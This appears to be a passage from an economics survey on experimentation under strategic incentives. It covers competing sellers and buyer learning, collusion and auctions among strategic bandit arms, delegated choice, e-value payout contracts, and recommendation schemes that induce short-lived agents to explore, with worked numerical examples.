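| Everyone together | +2.4 |

The trial costs 3 and the information it produces is worth 2.4 in total, so a planner would not want it. But the second clinic has no part in today's deal, and the two sellers and the first clinic together gain 2.4 + 2.4 − 1.2 = 3.6 from the information, which is more than 3. B asks for 2.4, A pays the first clinic 1.8 to take the new kit, and the trial goes ahead. A gains 0.6, the second clinic loses 1.2, and the market as a whole loses 0.6.

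If both sellers charged the same fixed price, the second clinic would gain 1.2 from the information, because it would buy whichever kit had proved better. The first clinic would ignore this gain and try the new kit too rarely, like a free-riding laboratory. When sellers compete on price, they raise their prices as soon as one kit proves better, so the second clinic loses 1.2 from the information instead. The first clinic ignores this loss too.

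With fixed prices, the first clinic tries the new kit only if the established one is worth less than 5.7. This is too little experimentation, since a planner would want a trial whenever the established kit is worth less than 6.7. Under price competition, the cutoff rises to 7.3, so the clinic sometimes tries the new kit when a planner would not want it to.

In an earlier working paper, *Market Experimentation and Pricing*, Bergemann and Välimäki (1996) describe the buyers as "information averse" and the sellers as preferring information. The inefficiency they find gets worse as the number of buyers grows, which makes sense because each sale then affects more people who have no part in it. The published paper adds a case in which a firm launches the new product in many separate markets, and sales approach the efficient path as the number of markets grows.

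A new seller may prefer some buyers to others. In a discussion paper version of *Experimentation in Markets* (1996), the new firm enters a segmented market by selling first to buyers who are "informationally inexpensive", presumably those who need the least compensation for what their purchases reveal. Kehoe and colleagues report that Eeckhout and Weng extended the model to two products of uncertain quality and found that the equilibrium is efficient only if both are equally informative, and that otherwise there is too much experimentation.

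### One owner or two

A single firm that owned both kits would not make this mistake. It could charge each clinic the full expected value of whatever it sold, so it would collect the entire surplus and want to maximize it.

| Established kit worth 7, second clinic arrives later | One owner | Two competing sellers |
|---|---|---|
| First clinic tries the new kit | no | yes |
| First clinic keeps | 0 | 8.6 |
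| Second clinic keeps | 0 | 2.8 |
| Sellers earn | 21 | 9 |
| Total value | 21 | 20.4 |

Both clinics would still choose competition. Its inefficiency costs 0.6 in total, while the monopolist takes everything.

*Heterogeneous Learning in Product Markets* (Kakhbod, Lanzani and Xing, 2021) makes this comparison in a continuous-time model. An established product gives each buyer a known flow of value, and a new one gives a noisy flow whose average is either higher or lower. Everyone sees all the results, as in a market with online reviews. All buyers value each product the same, but they differ in how much their experience reveals about the new product. For example, some write detailed reviews after using every feature, and others leave only a star rating.

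A planner would introduce the new product in stages. When confidence in it is low, only the most informative buyers should use it, because they produce the most information for the value they give up. Kakhbod and colleagues call this the beta phase. If the results are good enough, the less informative buyers should start using the product too, and if the results are bad enough, everyone should drop it.

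A monopolist who sells both products follows this plan exactly. It prices each product at its current expected value, so buyers get no surplus however good or bad the reviews are. Information is then worth nothing to them, and a sale to one buyer neither helps nor harms another. The monopolist does not need to know who writes the good reviews. Every buyer is indifferent between the two products at these prices, and in the efficient equilibrium the buyers who should try the new product choose it. This works only if the monopolist is free to price the two products differently.

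With two competing sellers, buyers keep a positive surplus. While everyone still uses the established product, for instance, each buyer keeps the expected value of the new one, again the second-best product. This surplus depends on public beliefs, so other people's purchases now affect it. Suppose the new seller is deciding whether to extend sales to a less informative buyer during the beta phase. Let k be the amount of information she would produce, and let I be what a unit of information is worth to each party. The planner extends sales when the current value given up is less than

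k(I for the two sellers + I for this buyer + I for the more informative buyer).

The competing sellers' prices leave out the last term. The more informative buyer is already using the product and has something to lose from further news, so the beta phase ends at an inefficient point. It still begins efficiently, so competition does not stop a promising product from getting its first trial. But competition can change whether the product goes on to reach all buyers. If confidence starts at 0.4 and the market drops the product when confidence falls to 0.3, the product reaches all buyers with probability 1/2 when the upper threshold is 0.5 and 1/3 when it is 0.6.

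The distortion vanishes if the less informative buyer teaches nothing, because k is then zero. It also vanishes if the buyers are identical, so it does not simply grow with the difference between them. Identical buyers have only one threshold, the point at which they all drop the product. Kakhbod and colleagues argue that information is worth nothing to the other buyers at that point, because further bad news is almost certain to end the experiment.

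This last result conflicts with the excessive experimentation that Bergemann and Välimäki found. Kakhbod and colleagues let sellers charge each buyer a different price and select the equilibrium most profitable for sellers, which may explain the difference. Their argument also relies on news arriving in tiny steps. In the two-clinic example, one purchase settles the question, so the second clinic could lose from the first trial. The case for competition when buyers are identical is therefore weaker than the case against it when buyers differ.

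Sellers could remove the distortion by contracting with several buyers at once. Whenever the new seller served a less informative buyer, it would also compensate the more informative one for her loss from the extra information. Kakhbod and colleagues prove that this makes competition efficient but doubt that most sellers could commit to such contracts. A platform that charges subscribers for shared reviews might come close to this arrangement.

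Monopoly loses its advantage if buyers have to pay for information before they buy, because they will not find out how well a product suits them if the seller then takes the whole benefit through the price. *Efficient Learning under Competition* (Albrecht and Whitmeyer, 2025) models this situation and shows that competition between two sellers can restore efficiency as the cost of information becomes negligible. Competition leaves buyers enough of the gain to make learning worthwhile.

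## Principals who do not know the distributions

The clinic and the manufacturers in the last section all knew how likely the new kit was to be good. Guo's funder knew how common each type of laboratory was, and the seller who used virtual indices needed to know the whole distribution of her customers' profits. A principal entering an unfamiliar field may know none of this. She sees only what each agent hands over, so she can't tell whether an arm is poor or the agent is keeping the proceeds.

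*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a principal who does not know the reward distributions. In each of T rounds, she pulls one of K arms, each of which is an agent. The arm privately receives a random reward between 0 and 1, passes as much of it as it likes to the principal and keeps the rest. The arms know each other's average rewards, but the principal does not. For example, she might choose repeatedly among three contractors whose average rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3.

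### How arms exploit a low-regret algorithm

Some bandit algorithms keep regret low even if an adversary chooses the rewards. Over T rounds with K arms, their regret δ is at most of order √(KT log K). This bound is o(T), meaning that it grows more slowly than T, so the regret per round becomes negligible as T grows.

However, the guarantee only covers what the arms pass on to the principal. If no arm ever passes anything on, the algorithm has zero regret even though the principal earns nothing.

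The simplest case has two arms that always yield 1 and can see each other's payments. Each arm passes on nothing until the other pays something, and passes on everything from then on. If arm 1 pays a little to attract more pulls, arm 2 responds by offering 1 in every later round. Whenever the principal then pulls arm 1 and receives w, her regret grows by 1 − w, which is the amount arm 1 keeps. Her algorithm guarantees that this regret is at most δ, so arm 1 can gain at most δ + 1 by starting to compete, which makes competing unprofitable.

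Collusion is harder if the arms see only which arm the principal pulls. They then have to keep their numbers of pulls about equal. With two arms, each follows three rules:

1. It works out from the algorithm and the history how likely it is to get the next pull.
2. If it has had fewer pulls than its rival and is less likely to get the next one, it offers a token payment θ = √(δ/T). Otherwise it offers nothing.
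3. If it ever falls more than 6√(Tδ) pulls behind, it passes on everything from then on.

Each time the algorithm pulls the leading arm while the other offers θ, its regret grows by θ. Its regret must stay below δ, so it can do this only about δ/θ = √(Tδ) times. The principal collects at most θT, which is also √(Tδ). If δ is about √(T log T), her income grows only slightly faster than T^(3/4), so her income per round tends to zero.

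With K arms, equal sharing gives the best arm μ₁/K per round, where μ₁ is the highest average reward. If that arm competed instead, the others would eventually offer their entire rewards, and it would keep only μ₁ − μ₂, its lead over the second-best arm. Braverman and colleagues proved that collusion can work whenever μ₁ − μ₂ is at most μ₁/K. For the three contractors, both amounts are 0.3, so the condition just holds.

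| Average per round | Arms share the pulls | Arms compete |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 0 | 0.6 |
| Arm with mean 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Arm with mean 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Arm with mean 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If the second arm's mean were 0.5, the best arm would earn 0.4 by competing and would not accept an equal share. Two arms can always solve this problem by sharing the pulls in proportion to their means. With means of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, the better arm would get three quarters of the pulls and keep 0.675 per round, compared with 0.6 if it competed. Whether three or more arms can always find such a division was left open.

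These results show that a bad equilibrium exists, but they don't show that the arms will reach it. To play it, the arms need to know the principal's algorithm well enough to compute its next move. The equilibrium is also approximate, since an arm might still gain o(T) by deviating. The same algorithms may have better equilibria.

### An auction for the remaining rounds

The principal does better if she asks the arms for their means and makes honesty pay. The mechanism that Braverman and colleagues propose has four steps:

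1. Pull each arm once. The amount it hands over is its bid.
2. Tell the highest bidder the second-highest bid. Pull that arm for almost all the remaining rounds, as long as it hands over exactly this amount each time. If it does so to the end, give it one more pull and let it keep the reward. If it ever pays a different amount, stop pulling it.
3. Pull each losing arm once and let it keep the reward.
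4. Pull each arm another u + ln w times on average, where w is its bid, and let it keep everything.

The constant u is 1 − ln(μ_min), where μ_min is the lowest positive mean, so the principal has to know at least a lower bound on the means.

An arm with mean μ pays w in the first step and gets back μ(u + ln w) in the last, so its net gain is largest at w = μ. If the arm with mean 0.6 bid 0.8, it would pay 0.2 more at the start and get back only 0.17 more at the end. If it bid 0.95, it would win at a price of 0.9, then refuse to pay and keep a single reward, the same as a losing arm gets in the third step. Bidding its true mean is a dominant strategy for an arm, meaning it is best whatever the other arms do.

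Over 10,000 rounds with the three contractors, u is about 2.2, the second step lasts 9,986 rounds, and the principal collects about 5,993. She would have received 6,000 by selling all 10,000 rounds at once in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so she loses only about 7 more by not knowing the means than she would in the auction. Both amounts are about a third below the first best of 9,000, because the best arm keeps the 0.3 per round by which its mean exceeds the second-best arm's.

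No mechanism with dominant strategies can guarantee her any fixed share of that lead. Suppose the second-best mean is 1/2 and the best mean is one of many evenly spaced values up to 1. The principal wants a share α of the gap, whichever value is the true one. An arm with a high mean can imitate one with a lower mean, so she must leave it an information rent. She could reduce this rent by pulling the arm less often when it reports a low mean, but then she would collect too little from an arm whose mean really is low. Braverman and colleagues show that, at the i-th value, she would have to give the arm at least a share

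α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i)

of all pulls. This sum grows without limit, so the required share eventually exceeds 1. With 31 possible values, she can't guarantee herself even a quarter of the gap.

The second-price rule also performs well in ordinary auctions where the seller has limited information about the bidders' value distributions. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that a second-price auction, with either a random minimum price or none, guarantees such a seller as much revenue in the worst case as any Bayesian incentive-compatible mechanism. A principal who knew the distributions could do better by refusing to pull an arm for less than a well-chosen price, as in the mechanism of Kakade and colleagues.

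### Arms without money, and arms that make mistakes

The winning contractor has to pay 0.6 even in a round when it receives nothing. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) assumes instead that an arm can never hand over more than it has just received. For example, an online shop can hide a sale from the principal but can't invent one. Under this restriction, Braverman and colleagues' earlier approach falls short of the second-highest mean by an additional amount of order T^(2/3). It explores for a fixed number of rounds, during which arms can hold back without losing pulls. The bonuses needed to keep them honest therefore grow with the length of that phase.

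Ben Yahmed and colleagues let the length of the trial depend on the payments. The principal pulls the remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its payments are clearly below the leader's. An arm that holds back gets dropped sooner, so smaller bonuses are enough. At the end, the winner gets back the difference between its own payments and the second-best average, if it has kept its payments up. Each losing arm gets a bonus that is larger the closer it came to the leader. Honest reporting is again a dominant strategy. The shortfall is now of order log(T)/Δ, where Δ is the gaps between the means. At worst, it is of order √(KT log T). For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and log T is about 14, although constant factors also matter.

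Mistakes are a more practical worry. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) examines a second-price rule that drops an arm as soon as it pays too little. In the paper's example, every arm is honest but has a small probability of making a mistake at each pull. The principal soon has no arms left, and her income is almost certainly o(T). If the probability of a mistake were 1%, an arm would survive for about 100 pulls on average.

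Their remedy is to collect bids once and then use an algorithm that keeps responding to performance, such as UCB (upper confidence bound). UCB always pulls the arm whose average reward so far plus an allowance for uncertainty is highest. In their model, arms want many pulls but dislike the effort that good work takes, and each can raise its reward up to its own ceiling. In equilibrium, the principal gets about the second-highest ceiling per round. Whatever the arms do, she gets at least the mean reward of the best honest arm, one that never hands over less than it receives.

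This is consistent with the collusion result, because in the model of Esmaeili and colleagues an arm can't see which other arms the principal pulls or even which round it is, so the arms can't keep their shares equal. Their guarantee also requires at least one honest arm. Braverman and colleagues had already covered a mixture of strategic and honest arms with a second version of their auction, in which the principal judges the winner by its average payment. Provided the strategic arms play their dominant strategies, the principal gets the greater of the second-highest mean among the strategic arms and the highest mean among the honest ones. If the contractor with a mean of 0.9 were honest, the principal would get 0.9 per round.

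### Agents who register the same arm many times

On a video platform, a creator who earns a fixed share of his videos' revenue can also manipulate the algorithm by uploading copies. Standard UCB tries every registered arm a certain number of times, so each copy brings him more pulls. Shin, Lee and Ok (2021), in *Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm against Strategic Replication*, proved that under UCB every agent gains by adding more copies, whatever the others do. The principal can end up spending all her rounds on copies, with regret that grows linearly in T.

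One solution is for UCB to first pick an agent by his overall record and then pick one of his arms. If an agent copies an arm, the copies compete only with his own arms, which makes it harder for the algorithm to find his best one. If each agent knows his best arm, he does best to register it once, and regret grows only like log T. The regret bound depends on the number of agents, not the number of arms. This helps because creating a fake agent, who may need his own bank account, is harder than duplicating an arm, such as a video.

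Some agents may copy their arms anyway. A more robust version samples a limited number of arms from each agent and explores the agents more, which raises regret to about √T log T. In simulations by Shin and colleagues, this version did much better when the agents with the best arms also made copies, but worse when the agent with the best arm made none.

The two-stage rule can fail if an agent doesn't know which of his arms is best, as Shin, Esmaeili and Hajiaghayi found in *Replication-proof Bandit Mechanism Design with Bayesian Agents* (2023). Suppose a creator has two videos, each equally likely to be a hit or a flop. If exactly one is a hit and he copies one at random, the algorithm must choose among either two hits and one flop or one hit and two flops. The first case is easier for the algorithm than the original pair, and the second is harder. Under UCB, the gain from the first case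 can outweigh the loss from the second for some numbers of rounds, so copying can benefit even an agent with no rivals.

A two-stage algorithm that tries every arm equally often and then commits to the best one removes this incentive, with regret of about √T up to logarithmic factors. But it relies on agents being unable to control the arms' rewards. Esmaeili and colleagues show that explore-then-commit algorithms fail when an arm can perform well during the trial and worse once the principal has committed to it.

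Agents can also lie about an arm's characteristics. *MESHA* (2026) considers hiring platforms that use candidates' reported features to decide whom to test, and shows that false reports can distort the testing enough for the platform to miss the best candidate.

### Learning which proposals to accept

In many cases the principal can't choose an arm. A client of a staffing agency, for example, sees only the worker the agency proposes, and can accept or refuse. If she knows the distributions of the workers' values, she can get at least half of the first best by accepting only proposals above a suitable threshold. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes this result by Kleinberg and Kleinberg. If she doesn't know the distributions, no rule for a single meeting with a single agent guarantees any fixed fraction of the first best. She may set the threshold so high that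 she gets nothing, or so low that the agent can propose his own favourite.

*Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the client and the agency meet repeatedly. Suppose the agency has workers worth 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 to the client and would rather send the less valuable ones. If the agency is myopic, the client can raise her demands step by step.

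| Round | Client accepts | Agency sends | Client's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anyone | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | above 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | above 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | above 0.9 | nobody | 0.9 |
| 5 and later | at least 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The client's total regret is 1.8, however long the relationship lasts. In general, regret against a myopic agent is at most of the order of the smaller of log log T and the number of options. If the workers' values vary randomly from round to round, the client can treat each possible threshold as an arm and run UCB on them. Her regret against the best fixed threshold is then of order √(T log T), if her expected payoff has a single smooth peak as the threshold varies.

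A far-sighted agency would send nobody in the second round. The client would conclude that 0.3 was the best available and accept such workers forever. If the agency doesn't discount the future, no algorithm can prevent regret from growing in proportion to T.

If it does discount, the client can deter this by reacting slowly. Suppose a payoff loses 10% of its value to the agency with each round, and every worker it places earns it at least 0.1. The client announces that each response will affect her demands only 46 rounds later. Everything the agency can earn from then on is worth less than 0.08 today, so it won't give up 0.1 now to mislead her. With γ as the agency's discount factor and y_min as its lowest payoff from a placement, Hajiaghayi and colleagues obtain regret of order

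[1/(1 − γ)] log(1/[(1 − γ)y_min]) + log T

when values are fixed. With random values, regret is again about √(T log T) under an additional assumption about how the two sides' payoffs are related.

The client needs to know y_min to choose the delay. If some placements are worth almost nothing to the agency, it loses almost nothing by refusing to make them, so even a distant benefit is worth waiting for. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that regret is proportional to T if y_min can be as low as e^(−T).

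### How much extra agents help

The client could also ask several agencies for proposals and pick one. Bechtel and Dughmi (2025) measure the benefit in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, assuming the principal knows the distributions. If k agents have options drawn from the same distributions, a simple threshold secures all but an O(ln k / k) fraction of the first best, and no rule can make this shortfall shrink faster than a multiple of 1/k.

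One way to see why a threshold works is to set it so high that each of the k agents has an acceptable option with probability only ln k / k. With ten agents, this probability is 23%, and there is a 7% chance that nobody has an acceptable option. With a hundred, the figures are 4.6% and 0.9%. Because acceptable options are so rare, an agent who has one is unlikely to have a second that is better for him and worse for the principal.

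Rivalry among agents contributes very little to the principal's guarantee. Bechtel and Dughmi show that the guarantee would be the same if the agents were trying to hurt her while keeping some chance of winning. More agents help her by bringing more options. If one agent holds all the valuable options, she can't be sure of more than half of the first best, however many others she invites. A funder should therefore look for laboratories with good ideas of their own, since adding weaker applicants to put pressure on a strong one won't improve the guarantee.

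### Asking agents to pay for a pilot study

In delegated search, the principal can verify what a proposal is worth to her. If she can learn this only from a trial, she can ask the agents to pay for one. Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas (2026), in *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts*, consider agents whose projects are either effective or ineffective. Agent i can enter by paying a known cost cᵢ for a pilot study, and the principal then divides a budget based on the data. She needs to know what data an ineffective project could produce, but not how many projects are effective or what the agents believe.

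The principal converts each study into an e-value, a non-negative number E whose average is at most 1 if the project is ineffective. Suppose an ineffective drug cures half of all patients and an effective one cures 80%. E starts at 1, and she multiplies it by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for each cure and by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for each failure. For an ineffective drug, the average multiplier is 1, so the average E is also 1. Seven cures and one failure give an E of 10.7.

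If she never pays agent i more than cᵢEᵢ, an agent with an ineffective project gets back at most his entry cost on average, so he can't expect to profit from entering. To protect the budget as a whole, she also limits each agent's share of the total payout to

ΔcᵢEᵢ / C,

where C is the sum of all entry costs and Δ is a limit she chooses. On average, an ineffective project's share is then at most Δcᵢ/C. Adding these up, the expected share paid to all ineffective projects is at most Δ, even if the studies' results are correlated.

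These limits allow a payout only if the sum of all cᵢEᵢ is at least C/Δ. Chugg and colleagues give an example with three agents, entry costs of 1 each, a Δ of 10% and a budget of 40. The e-values of 8, 20 and 18 add up to 46, which is above the required 30. Three simple payout rules satisfy both limits.

| Rule | Agent 1 (E = 8) | Agent 2 (E = 20) | Agent 3 (E = 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone cᵢEᵢ, scaled down to the budget | 7.0 | 17.4 | 15.7 |
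| Pay only agents whose own evidence is strong enough | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Pay as few agents as possible | 0 | 20 | 10 |

The second rule sorts the agents by cᵢEᵢ and finds the largest k for which k times the k-th highest value is at least C/Δ. Here k is 2, because 2 × 18 = 36 is enough but 3 × 8 = 24 is not. The third rule pays the agents in the same order until the total reaches C/Δ.

Agents with effective projects may still find it unprofitable to enter. A rival whose evidence grows faster with study size can take nearly the whole budget, however strong the other evidence is. Chugg and colleagues show that capping each e-value guarantees the others a minimum expected payout. They also extend the method to agents who arrive one after another and payouts that fund a further round of experiments. Both limits on ineffective projects depend on honest data, because agents in this model decide only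 whether to enter. An agent who could drop a few failures from his study would raise the average E of an ineffective drug above 1 and could profit from entering.

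## Steering short-lived agents by recommendations

Agents who can win part of a budget may be willing to pay for a pilot study, but drivers, diners and patients usually have no such stake in what they discover. Each is a short-lived agent, who chooses once and so prefers the arm that looks best now. The principal can't order him to choose another arm, but she can influence him through what she tells him, because she has seen the results of all earlier choices and he hasn't.

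### Why full disclosure stops exploration

*Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2012) studies a planner who wants to maximise the agents' average payoff. One of its motivating examples is the navigation app Waze, whose president has said that the app often sends drivers down a route because it has no information about that route.

In their numerical example, which Hörner and Skrzypacz retell as a choice between two roads, each road has an unknown but fixed value, so one trip reveals it. The safer road is equally likely to be worth anything between −1 and 5, with an average of 2, and the riskier one anything between −5 and 5, with an average of 0. Drivers know these ranges and their own place in line.

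The first driver takes the safer route. Suppose the planner publishes the driver's payoff. With probability 1/6 it is less than 0, in which case the second driver tries the riskier route and everyone after him takes the better of the two. Otherwise, every later driver also takes the safer route, and nobody learns what the riskier one is worth. For example, if the safer route is worth 0.5, nobody tries the riskier one, even though it is better with probability 45%.

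In the long run, drivers get 2 on average if they share nothing, 2.25 if the planner publishes everything, and 2.6 if someone has tried both routes. Publishing everything therefore gives drivers less than half of the possible gain.

The planner does better with a private recommendation. She tells the second driver to take the riskier route whenever the safer one was worth less than 1, and tells him nothing else. When he gets this recommendation, he infers that the safer route is worth between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. The riskier route is also worth 0 on average, so he is willing to take it. The chance that he tries the riskier route doubles to one in three, because the same recommendation covers cases in which he would want to switch if he knew the safer route's value and cases in which he wouldn't.

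By the revelation principle, a recommendation alone can achieve as much as any more detailed message. Extra detail would only help the driver work out when to refuse it.

### How later drivers finish the job

The third driver has a better reason than the second to accept the riskier route, because the planner may be recommending it after the second driver tried it and found it better. This possibility lets the planner also have the third driver test the riskier route when the safer route's value was too high for the second driver to agree to test it.

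Suppose earlier drivers have already tried the riskier route whenever the safer one was worth at most θ. For a safer route worth r, the chance to switch to a better riskier route is worth (5 − r)²/20 on average. Averaging over all values of r up to θ, with the remaining cases counted as zero, gives the next driver an expected gain of

[216 − (5 − θ)³] / 360.

If the driver must also be the first to try the riskier route when the safer one is worth between θ and θ′, he loses (θ′² − θ²)/12 on average. The planner raises θ′ until this loss equals the gain. For the third driver, θ is 1, the gain is 0.42 and θ′ is 2.46.

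| Driver | Tries the riskier route first if the safer one is worth | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | less than 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 1 to 2.46 | 24% |
| 4 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 18% |
| 5 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 15% |
| 6 | more than 4.45 | 9% |

Published versions of the example give other numbers. Hörner and Skrzypacz use 2.33 as the third driver's threshold. He would accept it, but it is lower than necessary. The working paper by Kremer and colleagues gives 3.23, which is too high to satisfy its own general condition. In both, the fourth driver completes the exploration, but the general condition implies that the sixth driver does.

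Kremer and colleagues proved that the planner should start by recommending the riskier route when the safer one has its lowest values, as in the table. A driver gives up less by trying the riskier route when the safer one is poor, so the planner can recommend it in more cases for the same expected sacrifice. Later drivers also have more to gain from switching when the safer route is poor.

Only a limited number of drivers have to explore. The total expected loss from trying the riskier route in every case is 2, the difference between the routes' averages, and each driver from the third onwards can take on at least 0.42 of it. The total loss compared with the first best therefore stays bounded however many drivers follow, and the loss per driver shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of drivers. If T is small, the planner should not have the riskier route tried in every case.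 With 100 drivers left, a trial is worthwhile only if the safer route is worth less than about 4.1.

Sometimes no message can start this process. Suppose the safer route is worth between 1 and 3 and the riskier one still between −5 and 5. The riskier route is better 30% of the time, but its average is 0, and the safer route is always worth at least 1. The second driver would therefore never want to switch after learning the safer route's value, so the planner has no such case to pool with the others. In general, she needs some chance that the first arm is worth less than the average of the second.

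### When one trial is not enough

One trip is enough to learn about a route, but a new product may need many buyers before anyone reports something useful. Che and Hörner model this case, and Hörner and Skrzypacz summarise the result. The product is good with probability p₀, and it is worth 1 to each consumer if good and 0 if bad. Most consumers give up c by trying it, where c is greater than p₀, so they won't try it without encouragement. The rest are fans who try it anyway. As in the exponential bandit, only a good product produces news, which reaches the planner at a rate proportional to the number of people trying it.

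Once she has good news, she recommends the product to everyone. Before that, she can recommend it to a randomly chosen share α of the ordinary consumers, who can't tell whether she has heard anything. Hörner and Skrzypacz call these early recommendations spamming.

Let p be her belief when no news has arrived. The average of her possible beliefs must equal the prior, so the probability q that she has good news by now satisfies p₀ = q + (1 − q)p. Hence

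q = (p₀ − p)/(1 − p).

A consumer who receives a recommendation gains 1 − c if there is news. If there is none, he loses c − p on average. He accepts as long as q(1 − c) is at least (1 − q)α(c − p). Substituting for q gives the largest credible share:

α = (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / ((1 − p₀)(c − p)).

With p₀ = 0.4 and c = 0.5, the share develops as follows.

| Belief without news | Chance that the planner has good news | Largest credible share |
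|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 8% | 28% |
| 0.30 | 14% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 50% |

At the start, nobody believes that the planner has learned anything, so she can't persuade ordinary consumers to try the product, even though information is most valuable then. As time passes, she is more likely to have heard good news, so her recommendations become more credible. But the longer she hears nothing, the more pessimistic she becomes, and eventually she no longer wants ordinary consumers to try the product. Experimentation therefore rises and then falls.

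If ordinary consumers are all of one type, a planner who can only recommend stops inducing them to experiment at the same belief as a planner who can give orders. After that, only the fans experiment in either case, so one more moment of trials is worth the same to both planners. But the planner who can only recommend learns more slowly. If one consumer in five is a fan, spamming at the maximum rate brings the belief down to 0.3 in about half the time the fans would take alone, while a planner who can give orders would need a fifth of the fans' time.

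Public recommendations restrict her further, because she can no longer spam some consumers and leave out others. If no news arrives, she does best to pick a random date and falsely claim then that it has. She makes at most one such claim. If she still has no news by some later date, she admits this and the ordinary consumers stop.

Competition between platforms may also weaken exploration. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe work by He (2016) in which consumers choose a platform and have some idea of whether they will arrive early or late. A platform can then attract early users by recommending what looks best now, but later users learn less as a result.

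### Hiding a trial among many rounds

Real travel times vary from day to day, and there are usually more than two routes. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) handles both complications by hiding one round of exploration among many ordinary rounds. Every recommendation must be incentive compatible given the agents' prior.

The method also works for the two routes, though less efficiently. After the first trip, the planner picks one of the next 25 drivers at random and sends him down the riskier route whatever the first driver found. She sends each of the other 24 down the route that looks better on the first driver's evidence. A driver told to take the riskier route may be the one picked at random, but more often the safer route has turned out to be worth less than 0. Before hearing his recommendation, each driver has a 1/25 chance of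 being picked, which would leave him 2 worse off on average. If he isn't picked, switching when the safer route is worth less than 0 gains him 1/12 on average across all cases. The expected loss of 2/25 equals the expected gain of (24/25) × (1/12), so he is just willing to follow the recommendation.

More generally, let G be how much better arm 2 looks than arm 1 on the planner's current data, and let ε be the chance that a given agent has to explore. He accepts arm 2 if

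(1 − ε)E[max(G, 0)] ≥ ε × (prior lead of arm 1).

Slivkins (2019) stresses in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that the exploring round must not use more information than the ordinary rounds. Otherwise, the planner's choice to explore could itself be evidence against the arm.

With noisy results, the planner repeats such phases and drops arms that are clearly worse. For m arms and a gap Δ between the best arm and the next, Mansour and colleagues obtain regret of at most

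c_P + c₀ × min[(m/Δ) log T, √(mT log T)],

where c₀ is a constant and c_P depends only on the prior. Apart from c_P, this is the rate that ordinary bandit algorithms achieve without having to persuade anyone. The earlier result of Kremer and colleagues for noisy rewards had regret of order T^(2/3), because it fixed the exploration schedule in advance.

The planner can also use the hidden rounds to run any other bandit algorithm, one step per phase. This slows the algorithm by a factor that depends on the prior. The planner can use it to learn things the agents don't care about, such as which arms are worst and should be banned.

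Under some priors, no scheme can get agents to try arm 2. Suppose arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by an amount that averages 0.1 and is independent of arm 1's value. Then results from arm 1 never make arm 2 look better than arm 1, however many the planner collects. Mansour and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. With independent arms, the condition is the same as for the two routes. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, proved that, apart from some degenerate cases, recommendations can get an arm tried if and only if every other arm has some chance of being worse than this arm's prior average.

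### What the first samples cost

Sellke and Slivkins also found that the planner can sometimes use Thompson sampling instead of a specially designed algorithm. This method, from the 1933 article on medical trials, picks each arm with the probability that it is best given the data. It is incentive compatible from the first round if all arms have the same prior average. Otherwise, it becomes incentive compatible once the planner has enough samples of every arm.

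Suppose an established treatment is known to work for 60% of patients, while the success rate of a new one is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. Without data, Thompson sampling picks the new treatment 40% of the time. A patient should refuse the new treatment, because the recommendation is random and the treatment works only half the time on average.

Now suppose the planner has seen one trial of the new treatment. Thompson sampling recommends the treatment with probability 64% after a success and 16% after a failure. A patient who gets this recommendation infers an 80% chance that the trial succeeded. He therefore expects a success rate of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, the same as for the established treatment, so a single trial is just enough to make him willing to follow the recommendation. Someone has to pay for that first trial, though, because the established treatment's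 success rate is certain to be at least 50%, so no recommendation could have persuaded a patient to try the new one.

For K independent arms, a sufficient number of samples of each is of order

(1/ε²) log(1/δ),

where ε is now the smallest average amount by which one arm can beat another, counting cases where it doesn't as zero, and δ is the smallest prior probability that any given arm is best. If the data revealed the arms exactly, Thompson sampling would always recommend the best one and an agent would gain at least ε by obeying. The samples have to be numerous enough to keep the estimation error below this gain. Further data never undo the result, because a success raises both an arm's expected reward and the chance that the algorithm picks it.

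For a standard family of priors with limited confidence, the required number of samples per arm grows only logarithmically with the number of arms, K. Sellke and Slivkins suggest that a platform could charge each new restaurant an entry fee to pay for these samples.

A planner who can't pay agents for samples has to collect them through recommendations, which can take a very large number of agents if their beliefs are firm. Suppose agents expect an established arm to be worth about 0.6 and a new one 0.5, and the planner already knows the established arm's exact value. The table shows how many agents she needs to hide one trial of the new arm if the agents' belief about the established arm follows a bell curve.

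| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the established arm is below 0.5 | Agents needed per hidden trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 13 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 237 |
| 0.02 | 0.00003% | 94 million |

Sellke and Slivkins speed this up by increasing exploration in each phase. Once there is a small chance that the planner has tried the new arm, a recommendation to use it may reflect good results, so she can explore a little more in the next phase. The probability that she has tried it grows by a constant factor per phase. If it grew by 10% per phase, it would rise from one in 94 million to certainty in about 190 phases.

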